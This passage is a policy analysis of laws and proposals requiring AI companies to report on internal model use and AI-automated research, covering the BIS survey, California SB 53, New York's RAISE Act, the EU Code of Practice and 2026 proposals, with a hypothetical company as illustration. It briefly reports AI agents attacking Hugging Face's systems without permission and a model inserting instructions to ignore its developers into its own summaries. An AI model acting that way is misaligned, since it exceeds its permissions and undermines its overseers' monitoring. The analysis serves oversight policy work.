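This protection suits the figures companies are least willing to publish, including the four measurements that Chan, Padarath and colleagues want governments to receive in confidence. It comes from the Act itself, so it would not depend on whether each figure counted as a trade secret under general law. But if BIS learned that several companies had stopped having people review changes to their training pipelines, it could not warn the public unless the president first found that secrecy harmed national defence. A president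 might have political or commercial reasons not to make that finding.

BIS also had to protect companies' answers from theft. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. It had decided, though, that companies would send their quarterly notifications by email, so a company's plans for its next large model could have been stored in an email inbox.

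### Revocation, and whether the power still exists

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after the order was issued. The revocation cancelled the instruction that BIS's proposed rule was meant to carry out. It did not formally withdraw the proposed rule, but a proposed rule imposes no duties by itself.

A final rule would have been somewhat harder to remove, because an agency generally has to consult the public again before it repeals one. But a hostile administration could have kept the rule and made it useless, because BIS wrote the questions and decided whether to follow up. Officials could have sent a few vague questions each quarter and not read the answers.

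Federal policy has since shifted to voluntary oversight. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 as an expansion of voluntary oversight for national security. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order gives the government limited access to models before release and explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance. That wording would leave room for mandatory reports, since a company can file a report and continue without permission, even if the policy behind the order does not favour them.

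The survey power has outlasted the order, but section 705, like most of the Act, expires unless Congress renews it. Most of the Act's powers ended on 30 September 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. In November, Congress extended the expiry date to 30 January 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a further extension to 30 September 2026, which Congress included in the annual defence act.

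The latest renewal almost certainly runs to 11 December 2026. The date comes from an August draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the spending bill before the House on 1 September contained a division with the same title, and National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the bill the next day. Unless someone removed the renewal clause between the draft and the signature, the power was in force in November 2026, but the government was not using it to require reports from AI companies.

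Congress will probably renew the Act again. It has done so at least 53 times since 1950, though it has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts full-year spending laws, another short extension or a mix of the two in December.

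If the Act lapsed, the survey power might continue for two years. Counsel Stack's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* reproduces section 705, which gives the president this power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the expiry clause does not exempt section 705, so a company that received a survey during a lapse could argue that the two-year period had expired with the rest of the Act. The government could argue that this reading would make the words about two years pointless.

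The president also has nearly the same power under a separate federal law, section 4818 of Title 10, which appears to have no expiry date. According to FindLaw, wilful refusal under that section is punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. But the section would be a worse legal fit. Its definition of national defence, according to PolicyRisk, covers military and atomic energy programmes, military aid, stockpiling, space and directly related activities. It omits homeland security and critical infrastructure, which would weaken the best argument for asking about a company's control over its own research.

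A president who wanted reports on automated research could probably have a first survey out within about three months, as Biden did. BIS has an approved clearance for industry surveys, and federal law bars penalties for ignoring a government questionnaire that lacks one. The next president could end the reports just as quickly. Larkmoor's filing was informative mainly because an official could compare two quarters. If each change of president interrupts the series, officials lose that comparison and have to build a new baseline, possibly when research is moving faster than it was when the reports stopped.

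## Frontier transparency proposals and the laws that followed

While BIS was preparing its quarterly survey, researchers and AI companies were proposing other ways to make the largest developers disclose more. Most of these proposals dealt with publicly released models. In September 2025, however, California enacted SB 53, which requires regular reports on the risks from models companies use internally. New York has since adopted nearly the same requirement, and a European code of practice partly overlaps with both laws. Under all three, companies report their views on risk, but none requires them to measure how much of their research is done by AI.

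### Proposals from 2024 and 2025

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies report different kinds of information to different recipients. Companies would tell only governments about the development and use of their models, including current and planned training runs. They would share information about risks, harmful incidents and safeguards with governments, independent experts and other developers. A company would see its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own.

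The scheme could be voluntary at first. Companies would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. A mandatory version would add penalties for false reports and legal protection for companies that filed. Reportable incidents included near misses. The scheme had no item for research done by AI, though officials could have inferred something about it from the entries on training techniques and current applications.

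No government adopted the whole scheme. Kolt and colleagues had suggested President Biden's executive order as one possible legal basis, but that order ended in January 2025. They also warned that a company that must disclose its safety test results may test less rigorously, a problem the later laws haven't solved.

In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the $1 billion spending test, proposed that companies tell the public about major capabilities while models are still in development. This would have covered models that companies use for research before release. Neither California nor New York adopted the idea, and both require a company to publish a report on a model only when it gives outsiders access to the model.

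In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader safety bill, SB 1047, and then convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and report harmful incidents to the government, and that the law protect whistleblowers. The legislature tried to carry out that advice with SB 53.

Anthropic published a transparency framework in July 2025. It would have required only the largest developers to tell the public how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to publish test results for each model on release. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, contains close counterparts to both duties. But because the framework didn't require test results until a model's release, a company could have used the model internally for months before having to publish them.

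### How internal use entered SB 53

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes late changes to the bill. In response to opponents, legislators dropped a requirement that companies publish risk assessments for models they used internally, and instead required them to send confidential summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). They also raised the revenue threshold for the largest developers from $100 million to $500 million and limited some reporting categories to incidents that caused actual harm.

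California agreed to keep the reports secret without asking for any of the sensitive measurements that Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommended governments receive. Confidentiality could have been worth granting in exchange for those measurements.

### What California receives

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI policy, sets out who must file. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning of the same model, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

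Only large developers have to report on internal use. Larkmoor, the hypothetical company with no revenue, would therefore send no summaries of its internal use, but it would have to report serious incidents because every frontier developer must. Corrie Labs would file nothing because its biggest training run was too small to make it a frontier developer.

Every three months, a large developer must send OES a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The duty to make such assessments arises indirectly, from a separate requirement that each large developer publish and follow a safety framework describing, among other things, how it assesses and manages this risk. If a developer commits in its framework to one assessment a year, it may have something new to summarise in only one quarter out of four. A developer can also replace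 the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable" one just by telling OES in writing.

The legal meaning of catastrophic risk narrows the summaries further. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

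- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list doesn't include faster research. If AI came to lead much more of a company's research within six months, as it did at Anthropic, the company would have to tell OES only if its assessment had treated the change as relevant to one of these dangers. It could then report the change in one sentence, without giving a number.

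If Larkmoor started selling its models and passed the revenue threshold, it could send OES only the judgement from its hypothetical filing that the risk remains low, and leave out all six measurements. An official who read two such summaries might notice no difference, even though experts were reviewing a much smaller share of changes to the training pipeline by the second. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might make Larkmoor's lawyers wary of sending so little, but the law doesn't require the summary to include any particular figure.

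OES also has few duties once a summary arrives. SB 53 requires it to review the incident reports that companies file, but not the summaries. The law expressly allows OES to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention summaries. It is therefore unclear whether OES could forward a worrying summary to federal experts.

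### Incidents that count and incidents that don't

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

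Few incidents qualify. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

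These limits help explain why SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The agents attacked another company's systems without permission, but there were no reports of injuries or of damage anywhere near $1 billion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that not covering the attack was a mistake. Kolt and colleagues' scheme would have covered the attack, because it includes cybersecurity incidents whether or not anyone gets hurt.

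The cases that OpenAI disclosed in September are harder to classify. One model, when summarizing its own work, included instructions to ignore its developers' messages. That might count as using deception to subvert monitoring, but OpenAI would have to report it only if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would make that judgement first, and if it decided that the risk was not materially higher, OES would probably never learn of the case.

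OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would help with attacks like the one in July if lawmakers also made companies report what the monitoring found. OES would still learn nothing about automated research that caused no incidents, and a company can hand over most of its research to AI without causing one.

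### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and immediately sought changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the Act with SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

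The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, copies California's main definitions and its quarterly summaries. Companies will send them to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The differences mostly favour the regulator:

- A company that wants to report less often needs the office's agreement.
- Incident reports are due within 72 hours. The clock starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe so.
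- The office may pass summaries of internal-use assessments, as well as incident reports, to other government bodies.
- A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years.

The disclosure statements will give officials a list of the companies that must report to them, and California has no such list. But the statements won't show which models a company is using internally. The Act also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer might try to keep its research models out of the state.

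The most promising part of New York's Act for reporting on automated research is the office's power to make rules. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The Act gives examples, such as more information after an incident, but doesn't limit the office to them. Without a new law, the office could probably require companies to report what share of changes to the training pipeline human experts review. Tying each figure to a specific danger, such as one model sabotaging the training of the next, would give the office a good answer if a company objected that the requirement went beyond the Act's concern with catastrophic risk.

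### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Companies that sign the Code give the EU's AI Office a Model Report when they put on the market a model with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Under Measure 7.1 of the Code's safety chapter, the report describes how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. This comes closer to disclosure of automated research than any requirement in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

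The description can still be a paragraph of prose that omits how much of the work the model did. It may also arrive late. If a company starts using a model for research in July and puts it on sale in November, the AI Office reads about the July research in November, when the company may already be using a newer model. The three unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic suggest this delay is realistic.

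Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that a company must update its Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools or more computing power to run on. But the company judges what is material, so it could make many small changes and treat each as too minor to report, even if together they transformed the model. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for a model that never goes on the market, officials would mainly get the company's safety framework, which is only a "high-level description" of its processes, and reports of any serious incidents.

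It is also unsettled whether the Act covers purely internal models. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises a legal memorandum by an AI safety organisation, argues that it covers most of them and offers four readings that would bring an internal system within its scope:

- The developer puts the system into service in the EU for its own use.
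- The developer makes the system available on the EU market for business use, which could include its own business.
- The developer, or some of its staff, use the system in the EU.
- The system runs elsewhere, but people in the EU use its output.

These readings fit AI systems better than the models inside them. The Act applies to developers who put a system into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. To cover models, Apollo relies on Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, under which a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system that is in service. A research model nearly always works inside such a system, because it needs tools and permissions to run experiments.

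The main objection is that Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and a company could argue that this covers AI research. Apollo replies that the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, and Kwon and Casper agree that speeding up the development of commercial models should not qualify. Their argument is convincing for Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell the resulting models. It is a little weaker for a company like Larkmoor that sells nothing yet, although its investors presumably expect products.

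Article 2(8) separately exempts research and testing done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo takes this to mean work done before any deployment, including internal deployment. But it is hard to say when internal testing ends and internal use begins if a model helps with experiments from its first day. Apollo calls the Act's application to internal AI an open question. All four readings also require some link to the EU, so a company could try to avoid the Act by keeping its research models and their output away from its European offices.

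If Apollo is right about Recital 97, European officials might be entitled to a Model Report earlier than Kwon and Casper suggest. Kwon and Casper accept the recital as a reason to think the Act covers internal models, but they assume that no Model Report is due until a model goes on sale. If using a model internally as part of a working system counts as placing it on the market, the company would seem to owe the report at that point, including the description under Measure 7.1. The AI Office would then learn about a research model before any customer could buy it.

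The table compares the main filings to governments in the three jurisdictions.

| Filing | Trigger | Contents | Recipient | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: internal-use summary | A large developer has assessed catastrophic risk from internal use | Summary of the assessment | OES | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| California: incident report | Critical safety incident | Date, description, why it qualifies, any link to internal use | OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
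| New York: internal-use summary | As in California | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or another schedule that the office accepts; from January 2027 |
| New York: incident report | As in California | As in California | The same office | Within 72 hours; from January 2027 |
| New York: disclosure statement | A large developer develops or runs a frontier model in the state | Company's identity, main owners, contacts | The same office | Before it does so, then at least every two years; from January 2027 |
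| EU: Model Report | Company puts a model with systemic risk on the market | Capabilities, test results, uses, including development of other models | AI Office | When the model goes on the market, with updates after material changes |
| EU: serious incident report | Serious incident at any stage of a model's life | Account of the incident | AI Office | After the incident |

### The gaps that Kwon and Casper found

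In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the three regimes and a proposed federal law and found three shared weaknesses: their coverage of internal models is unclear, their checks can't keep up with constant change, and officials can't find out for themselves what a company is running.

On coverage, they object that both states require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". This complaint is fair for the safety frameworks but matters less for the quarterly summaries, because that duty refers to "internal use" without requiring it to be extensive. A company can't avoid a summary by claiming that only a few teams use the model, though it could still say it had carried out no assessment.

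Constant change is a more serious problem. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily in February while giving it new tools and new work. By March the model may be far more capable, but no single change was large enough to require disclosure under the company's own criteria. The quarterly summary might eventually mention the result, if the company has reassessed the model.

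Officials can't easily notice such changes without the company's help, because internal models don't attract the user complaints, outside testing and press coverage that released models do. This can weaken even a strong legal power, such as the one in the federal bill that Kwon and Casper examine. The bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department would have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on deployment without compliance would apply only once the company made a model available to others. A company could therefore run a powerful internal model for years without anyone in government noticing a violation.

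Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without choosing between them. Lawmakers could base duties on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would target the right models, but officials would have to trust the company's description. Lawmakers could instead set a threshold for the total computing power a company uses to run a model, which is easier to verify but may not track risk closely. For automated research, this threshold has the advantage of counting the computing power that Larkmoor uses to run its research agents for a year. The BIS rule would have left this out because running a trained model isn't training.

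They also suggest that companies file the evaluation data behind their summaries and explain their methods. Officials could then check some of the reasoning themselves, but would still know little about automation, because an evaluation measures what a model can do, not how much work the company gives it. A model that passes every test of research skill might do 5% or 50% of the company's research.

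### What companies have filed so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a large developer on the three-month schedule should have sent OES about three summaries by November. There appears to be no public account of these summaries, so the public can't tell what they contain or whether every large developer has filed. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page where companies file, has instructions on what to submit but no count of filings.

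Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a section on the risks from automated research, so Anthropic probably had to send OES a summary of it. The report's public and private versions gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the work. Because SB 53 requires only a summary, the one OES received could have matched either version or left out any estimate of the speedup.

The first official information should come by 1 January 2027, when OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised report on critical safety incidents. The report doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries. It could show very few incidents or none, which would be hard to interpret because the definition of a critical safety incident left out the Hugging Face attack.

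By the same date, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It invites public comments through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department could propose a spending test that would cover a company like Larkmoor, but the legislature would have to adopt it. SB 53 asks the department to review which companies must file, but not what goes into the summaries.

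## Proposals for reports on research automation itself

California's review could bring more companies into its reporting system, but officials still wouldn't learn how much of any company's research is done by AI. Several American proposals from summer and autumn 2026 address that question directly. ARI's is the most complete and would be mandatory. Most of the others rely on companies to volunteer the figures.

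### ARI's quarterly filings

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation on 10 August 2026, proposes a federal law. The government would set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks, examine whether companies meet them, and receive confidential reports on the automation of AI R&D. The plan covers five kinds of risk, including biological weapons and large-scale manipulation, but only automated research has its own reporting programme.

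ARI gives three reasons for this. Faster research can bring every other danger forward, perhaps faster than officials can revise their standards. As automation grows, people oversee less of the work, which makes a reporting system more necessary and leaves less time to set one up. And nobody knows whether using AI to improve AI will lead to runaway acceleration or stall, because the evidence comes from internal deployments that companies have reasons to keep private. The third reason is the most persuasive because it holds even if the danger turns out to be small. If officials could see that progress was stalling, they would have good reason to leave companies alone.

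A company would have to file if it had trained or begun to train a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Larkmoor would almost certainly qualify, because the second test is based on spending, not revenue. Corrie Labs would be exempt because its largest training run is below the compute threshold. ARI wants the regulator to review that threshold at fixed intervals and eventually to define covered models by their capabilities, which might bring Corrie Labs under the requirement.

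Under ARI's plan, covered companies would file figures on automation every quarter and report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The timetable comes from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Listed companies file their accounts on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of their financial year, and report important events in between on Form 8-K.

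The quarterly figures fall into four categories, which Congress would write into the law. The blueprint names only one of them, "safety, evaluation, and oversight". The regulator would decide the subcategories, the measurement rules and the filing deadlines. This would let the reports change with research methods, but it also leaves most of their content undecided.

#### The share of computing power

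The main figure in each category is the share of computing power used for autonomous work. ARI wants figures outsiders can audit, so it treats companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI did, only as supplements. That seems right, since METR gave very little weight to the productivity gains Anthropic's staff reported.

The autonomous share still needs a careful definition. The blueprint doesn't specify whether it includes experiments that agents design and launch, so two companies could honestly count it differently. In Larkmoor's latest quarter, running research agents took 27% of its computing costs. If those agents also designed and launched experiments that took another 40%, the autonomous share could be either 27% or 67%.

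The share can also fall when agents are doing as much research as before. If Larkmoor halved the computing its agents need for the same work and changed nothing else, the share would drop from 27% to about 16%. Rule-writers could avoid both problems by asking for separate figures for running agents and for the experiments that agents launch, and by asking for total amounts as well as shares.

#### The test of meaningful oversight

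Each filing would also assess human review against a fixed test and support that assessment with auditable rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. ARI's test has four conditions. The figures in the second column below are illustrative and do not come from the blueprint.

| ARI's condition | A figure that would bear on it | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
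| People can and do intervene before AI output enters the wider research work | Share of AI-written changes that reviewers rejected or altered | A low share could mean good work or careless reviewers |
| The volume and speed of output still let a supervisor properly assess each action | Median time per review | A company can lengthen reviews by reviewing less |
| The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify the system's safety | Share of reviews with a full log of what the agent did | A full log is useless if the reviewer can't follow it |
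| Review rules ensure real human control over autonomous decisions | Share of decisions that AI can't carry out without approval | The company chooses what counts as a decision |

The volume condition matters most, because a review rate alone can hide a sharp drop in the quality of review. In the earlier version of Larkmoor's filing, experts reviewed 2,700 of 5,000 changes. If 20 experts each spent two hours a day on this for 60 working days, they had about 53 minutes per change. If they each spent only 12 minutes a day, they had about five minutes per change. The review rate would be 54% in both cases.

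The blueprint also sets no pass mark. If a company reported that its supervisors no longer had time to assess each action, the test itself would not require it to slow down. Any such requirement would have to come from the company's safety framework or the federal standards.

#### Material changes

CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* describes the SEC rule that a public company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days if it determines that the incident is material to investors. Automation tends to grow gradually, whereas a break-in usually happens on a specific date. The share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and there may have been no single day when staff would have called the change material. A numerical trigger would leave less to the company's judgement. For example, the rules could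 require a filing whenever any figure has moved ten points since the last quarterly report.

In a material-change filing, the company would also report which responses in its safety framework the change had activated. ARI's plan requires every framework to set thresholds for automated research at which the company must act, so officials would learn both how big a jump in automation was and how the company responded. Neither California's nor New York's summaries have to include this information.

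#### Secrecy and penalties

The filings would be confidential, and exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act would protect any trade secrets in them. The public would get summaries from the safety, evaluation and oversight category, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to outsiders than the other categories. The government would also publish an annual report that combines figures across companies.

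Investors, journalists and competitors all read the 10-Qs that companies file with the SEC, and any of them may notice that something is wrong. ARI borrows the SEC's timetable, but its filings would not have those readers, so the regulator would have to catch nearly every error itself. If the regulator doubted a filing, it could examine the company's internal records or hire an accredited outside firm to do it.

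The blueprint would penalize companies for knowingly making false statements and for failing to keep the required records. It would protect companies that found and corrected their own mistakes in good faith, and it would never penalize a company for a truthful disclosure alone. The blueprint doesn't propose penalty amounts. If Congress copied the $10,000 maximum fine in the Defense Production Act, it would do very little to deter a company of Larkmoor's size.

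The protection for truthful disclosure is also weaker than it sounds. A truthful filing could lead to stricter reporting duties, serve as evidence that the company had broken its own framework, or show that it had reached a threshold at which it must stop work. A company could avoid these consequences without lying by choosing the counting method that gave the lowest number wherever the rules allowed a choice.

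The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, by which time officials could have up to 36 quarterly filings from each company. A president could not cancel it by revoking an executive order, the way President Trump revoked the one behind BIS's survey. But an unwilling administration could leave the filings unread.

In late October, ARI returned to the subject with a framework that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models, as described in DiMolfetta (2026), *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. According to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026), major developers would have to report any use of their own AI in building its successors, and the extent of that use. This is the same basic duty as in August. It is unclear whether the October framework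 names the other three categories or defines a material change, which are the details the plan most needs.

### A bill for companies that volunteer

Representatives George Whitesides (D-California) and Pat Harrigan (R-North Carolina) announced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act on 29 August 2026. The bill would work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026), the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements. MeriTalk reports that CAISI would track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, and that federal tests of a model before release would have to measure this ability directly. Evaluators could also ask participating companies for internal figures on AI-assisted development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and the methods behind them.

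Combining tests with a company's own figures is useful because tests show what a model can do, while the figures show how much work the company gives it. An evaluator with both could distinguish a company that is holding back a capable model from one that is relying heavily on a poor one. Asking for methods is just as useful. If Anthropic submitted its index and OpenAI submitted its evidence for an automated "research intern", CAISI could at least work out how the two differ.

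But a power to ask for these figures is weaker than a requirement that companies provide them. Harrigan's office said that participation would remain voluntary and that the bill would create no new mandates for companies, so a company that disliked the questions could stay out of testing altogether. It isn't clear whether a company that joined the tests could still decline to give its figures.

If evaluators make requests when a company submits a model for testing before release, the answers could also arrive months after the model began doing research. Larkmoor releases nothing, so it might never receive a request. Outsiders also can't judge how much the bill would add to what evaluators already do. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

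Even so, the bill would cost little to implement, and it could produce the first automation figures that a government body had collected and compared. It would be useful mainly for testing the questions.

### Public sharing without a mandate

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for a think tank called the Institute for Progress, would have companies publish facts about automation voluntarily. Congress would require disclosure mainly about how companies manage the risks. The report lists five kinds of information:

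- the general science of AI, such as how much each stage of training contributes to progress
- how well models do the tasks that make up AI research, from debugging code to choosing which experiments to run
- what each company is automating, including how often people review each type of task and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones
- how each company manages the risks of automated research, and what incidents have occurred
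- the "model behaviour specification", a document that sets out the values and rules a company trains its model to follow.

Officials would learn most about the pace of automation from the third item. It includes the ratio of computing power used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones, which would fill the gap in ARI's measure of computing power.

Fist and colleagues find almost no legal duty to publish anything under the first three items, and they don't recommend creating one. They want employees to press their managers for openness, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to restore an older norm of publishing such information. As recently as 2020, OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data, and in 2022 Google published findings on how capability grows with computing power and data.

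They also think that worries about secrecy are manageable, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the general science already. They argue that the public interest in disclosing what individual companies are automating outweighs commercial sensitivity. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies have not matched.

This reasoning supports a mandate better than a request. If the public interest outweighs a company's commercial concerns, those concerns are a poor reason to let the company refuse. Under the report's general criteria, policies should impose little burden if the risks turn out to be small, and should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse, which may explain why the report stops short of a mandate. But requiring companies to file a few figures confidentially would also impose little burden.

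The history is also discouraging. Companies chose to give up the openness of 2020, presumably because their methods had become valuable, and those methods are worth much more now.

The paper does favor legislation on risk management, and it points to three existing bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. New York will require something similar, and neither would require figures on automation.

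The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 goes further and would require a report on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The word "unprompted" could defeat the purpose, because research agents normally do research when staff tell them to. The duty also depends on what a model can do, so a company might file one report when a model first shows the ability, then automate the rest of its research without filing another.

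The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025 would protect employees who report dangers or violations of the law. It would not require companies to report figures, but it could matter a great deal because reviewers might be the only people who knew if review of AI-written changes had become a formality.

### What officials would need to know

In a September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues set out three priorities for policymakers, the first of which is to get a clearer view of automated research inside companies. Chan's co-authors include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark's support doesn't commit their employers, but it suggests that some senior people at companies that would have to report on this research consider such reports workable. Chan and colleagues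 say policymakers should consider requiring standardised reports to governments and third-party auditors on three subjects.

**Whether an intelligence explosion is possible.** If AI does all of a company's research, better software lets the company run more or better AI researchers on the same machines, and these find further improvements. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. The paper measures the balance between these effects with *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. If it equals 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress speeds up for as long as *r* stays above 1.

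Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

The estimates rely on limited data. Better ones would require knowing how companies divide their R&D spending among staff, computing for experiments, and computing for running AI researchers. Larkmoor's invented filing gives nearly this breakdown. In the latest quarter, agents accounted for about 21% of its R&D spending, other computing 57%, and staff and everything else 22%. A quarter earlier, the figures were about 9%, 62% and 29%. Two quarters of figures from one company would not be enough to estimate *r*, but several years might be, if the company also reported how quickly its software was becoming more efficient.

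Reports would cover the extent of automation, such as the share of research contributions made by AI, and the pace of progress, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Officials would need both from the same company to judge whether automation had begun to speed up progress. If automation rose but progress did not speed up, something else, perhaps a shortage of computing power, would probably be holding the research back. If progress sped up without more automation, the cause might be new chips or a human discovery.

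To show whether people still have control, companies would report how they decide to widen the internal use of research models, where these models take part in high-stakes decisions, how people oversee them, and what incidents have occurred. This information overlaps heavily with the one category ARI names.

The paper favours stronger duties for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or pass some threshold of it. It leaves open how often companies would report, under which law, and with what penalties. It therefore complements ARI's blueprint, which has a timetable and penalties but three categories that have yet to be named. The spending split and the two measures of automation and pace would be good candidates for those categories.

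### What OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House want

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists among the blueprint's elements a stronger CAISI, the government body that would evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. CAISI could test a model's research skills on its own, but it would need data from inside a company to tell how much the company's models were speeding up the development of their successors. The institute objects more generally that OpenAI's proposed duties depend on earlier steps that the company doesn't spell out. A duty to report automation figures in a standard form seems to be one of those steps.

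Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* relays a Politico report that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic says the bill represents the proposals in a framework it has promoted since June.

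The reported provisions concern when the government may stop a model, and none deals with how much research AI is doing. If the full draft doesn't require companies to report this either, Anthropic could still stop publishing its index, and its competitors would not have to publish one. A government that could act only on an imminent risk would especially need regular figures, because it would have little time to catch up once the risk was imminent.

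Unlike all the bills, the White House accord of late September 2026 has no legal force. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary safety principles, which President Trump called "morally binding". Trump then set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology, so it should report in February 2027.

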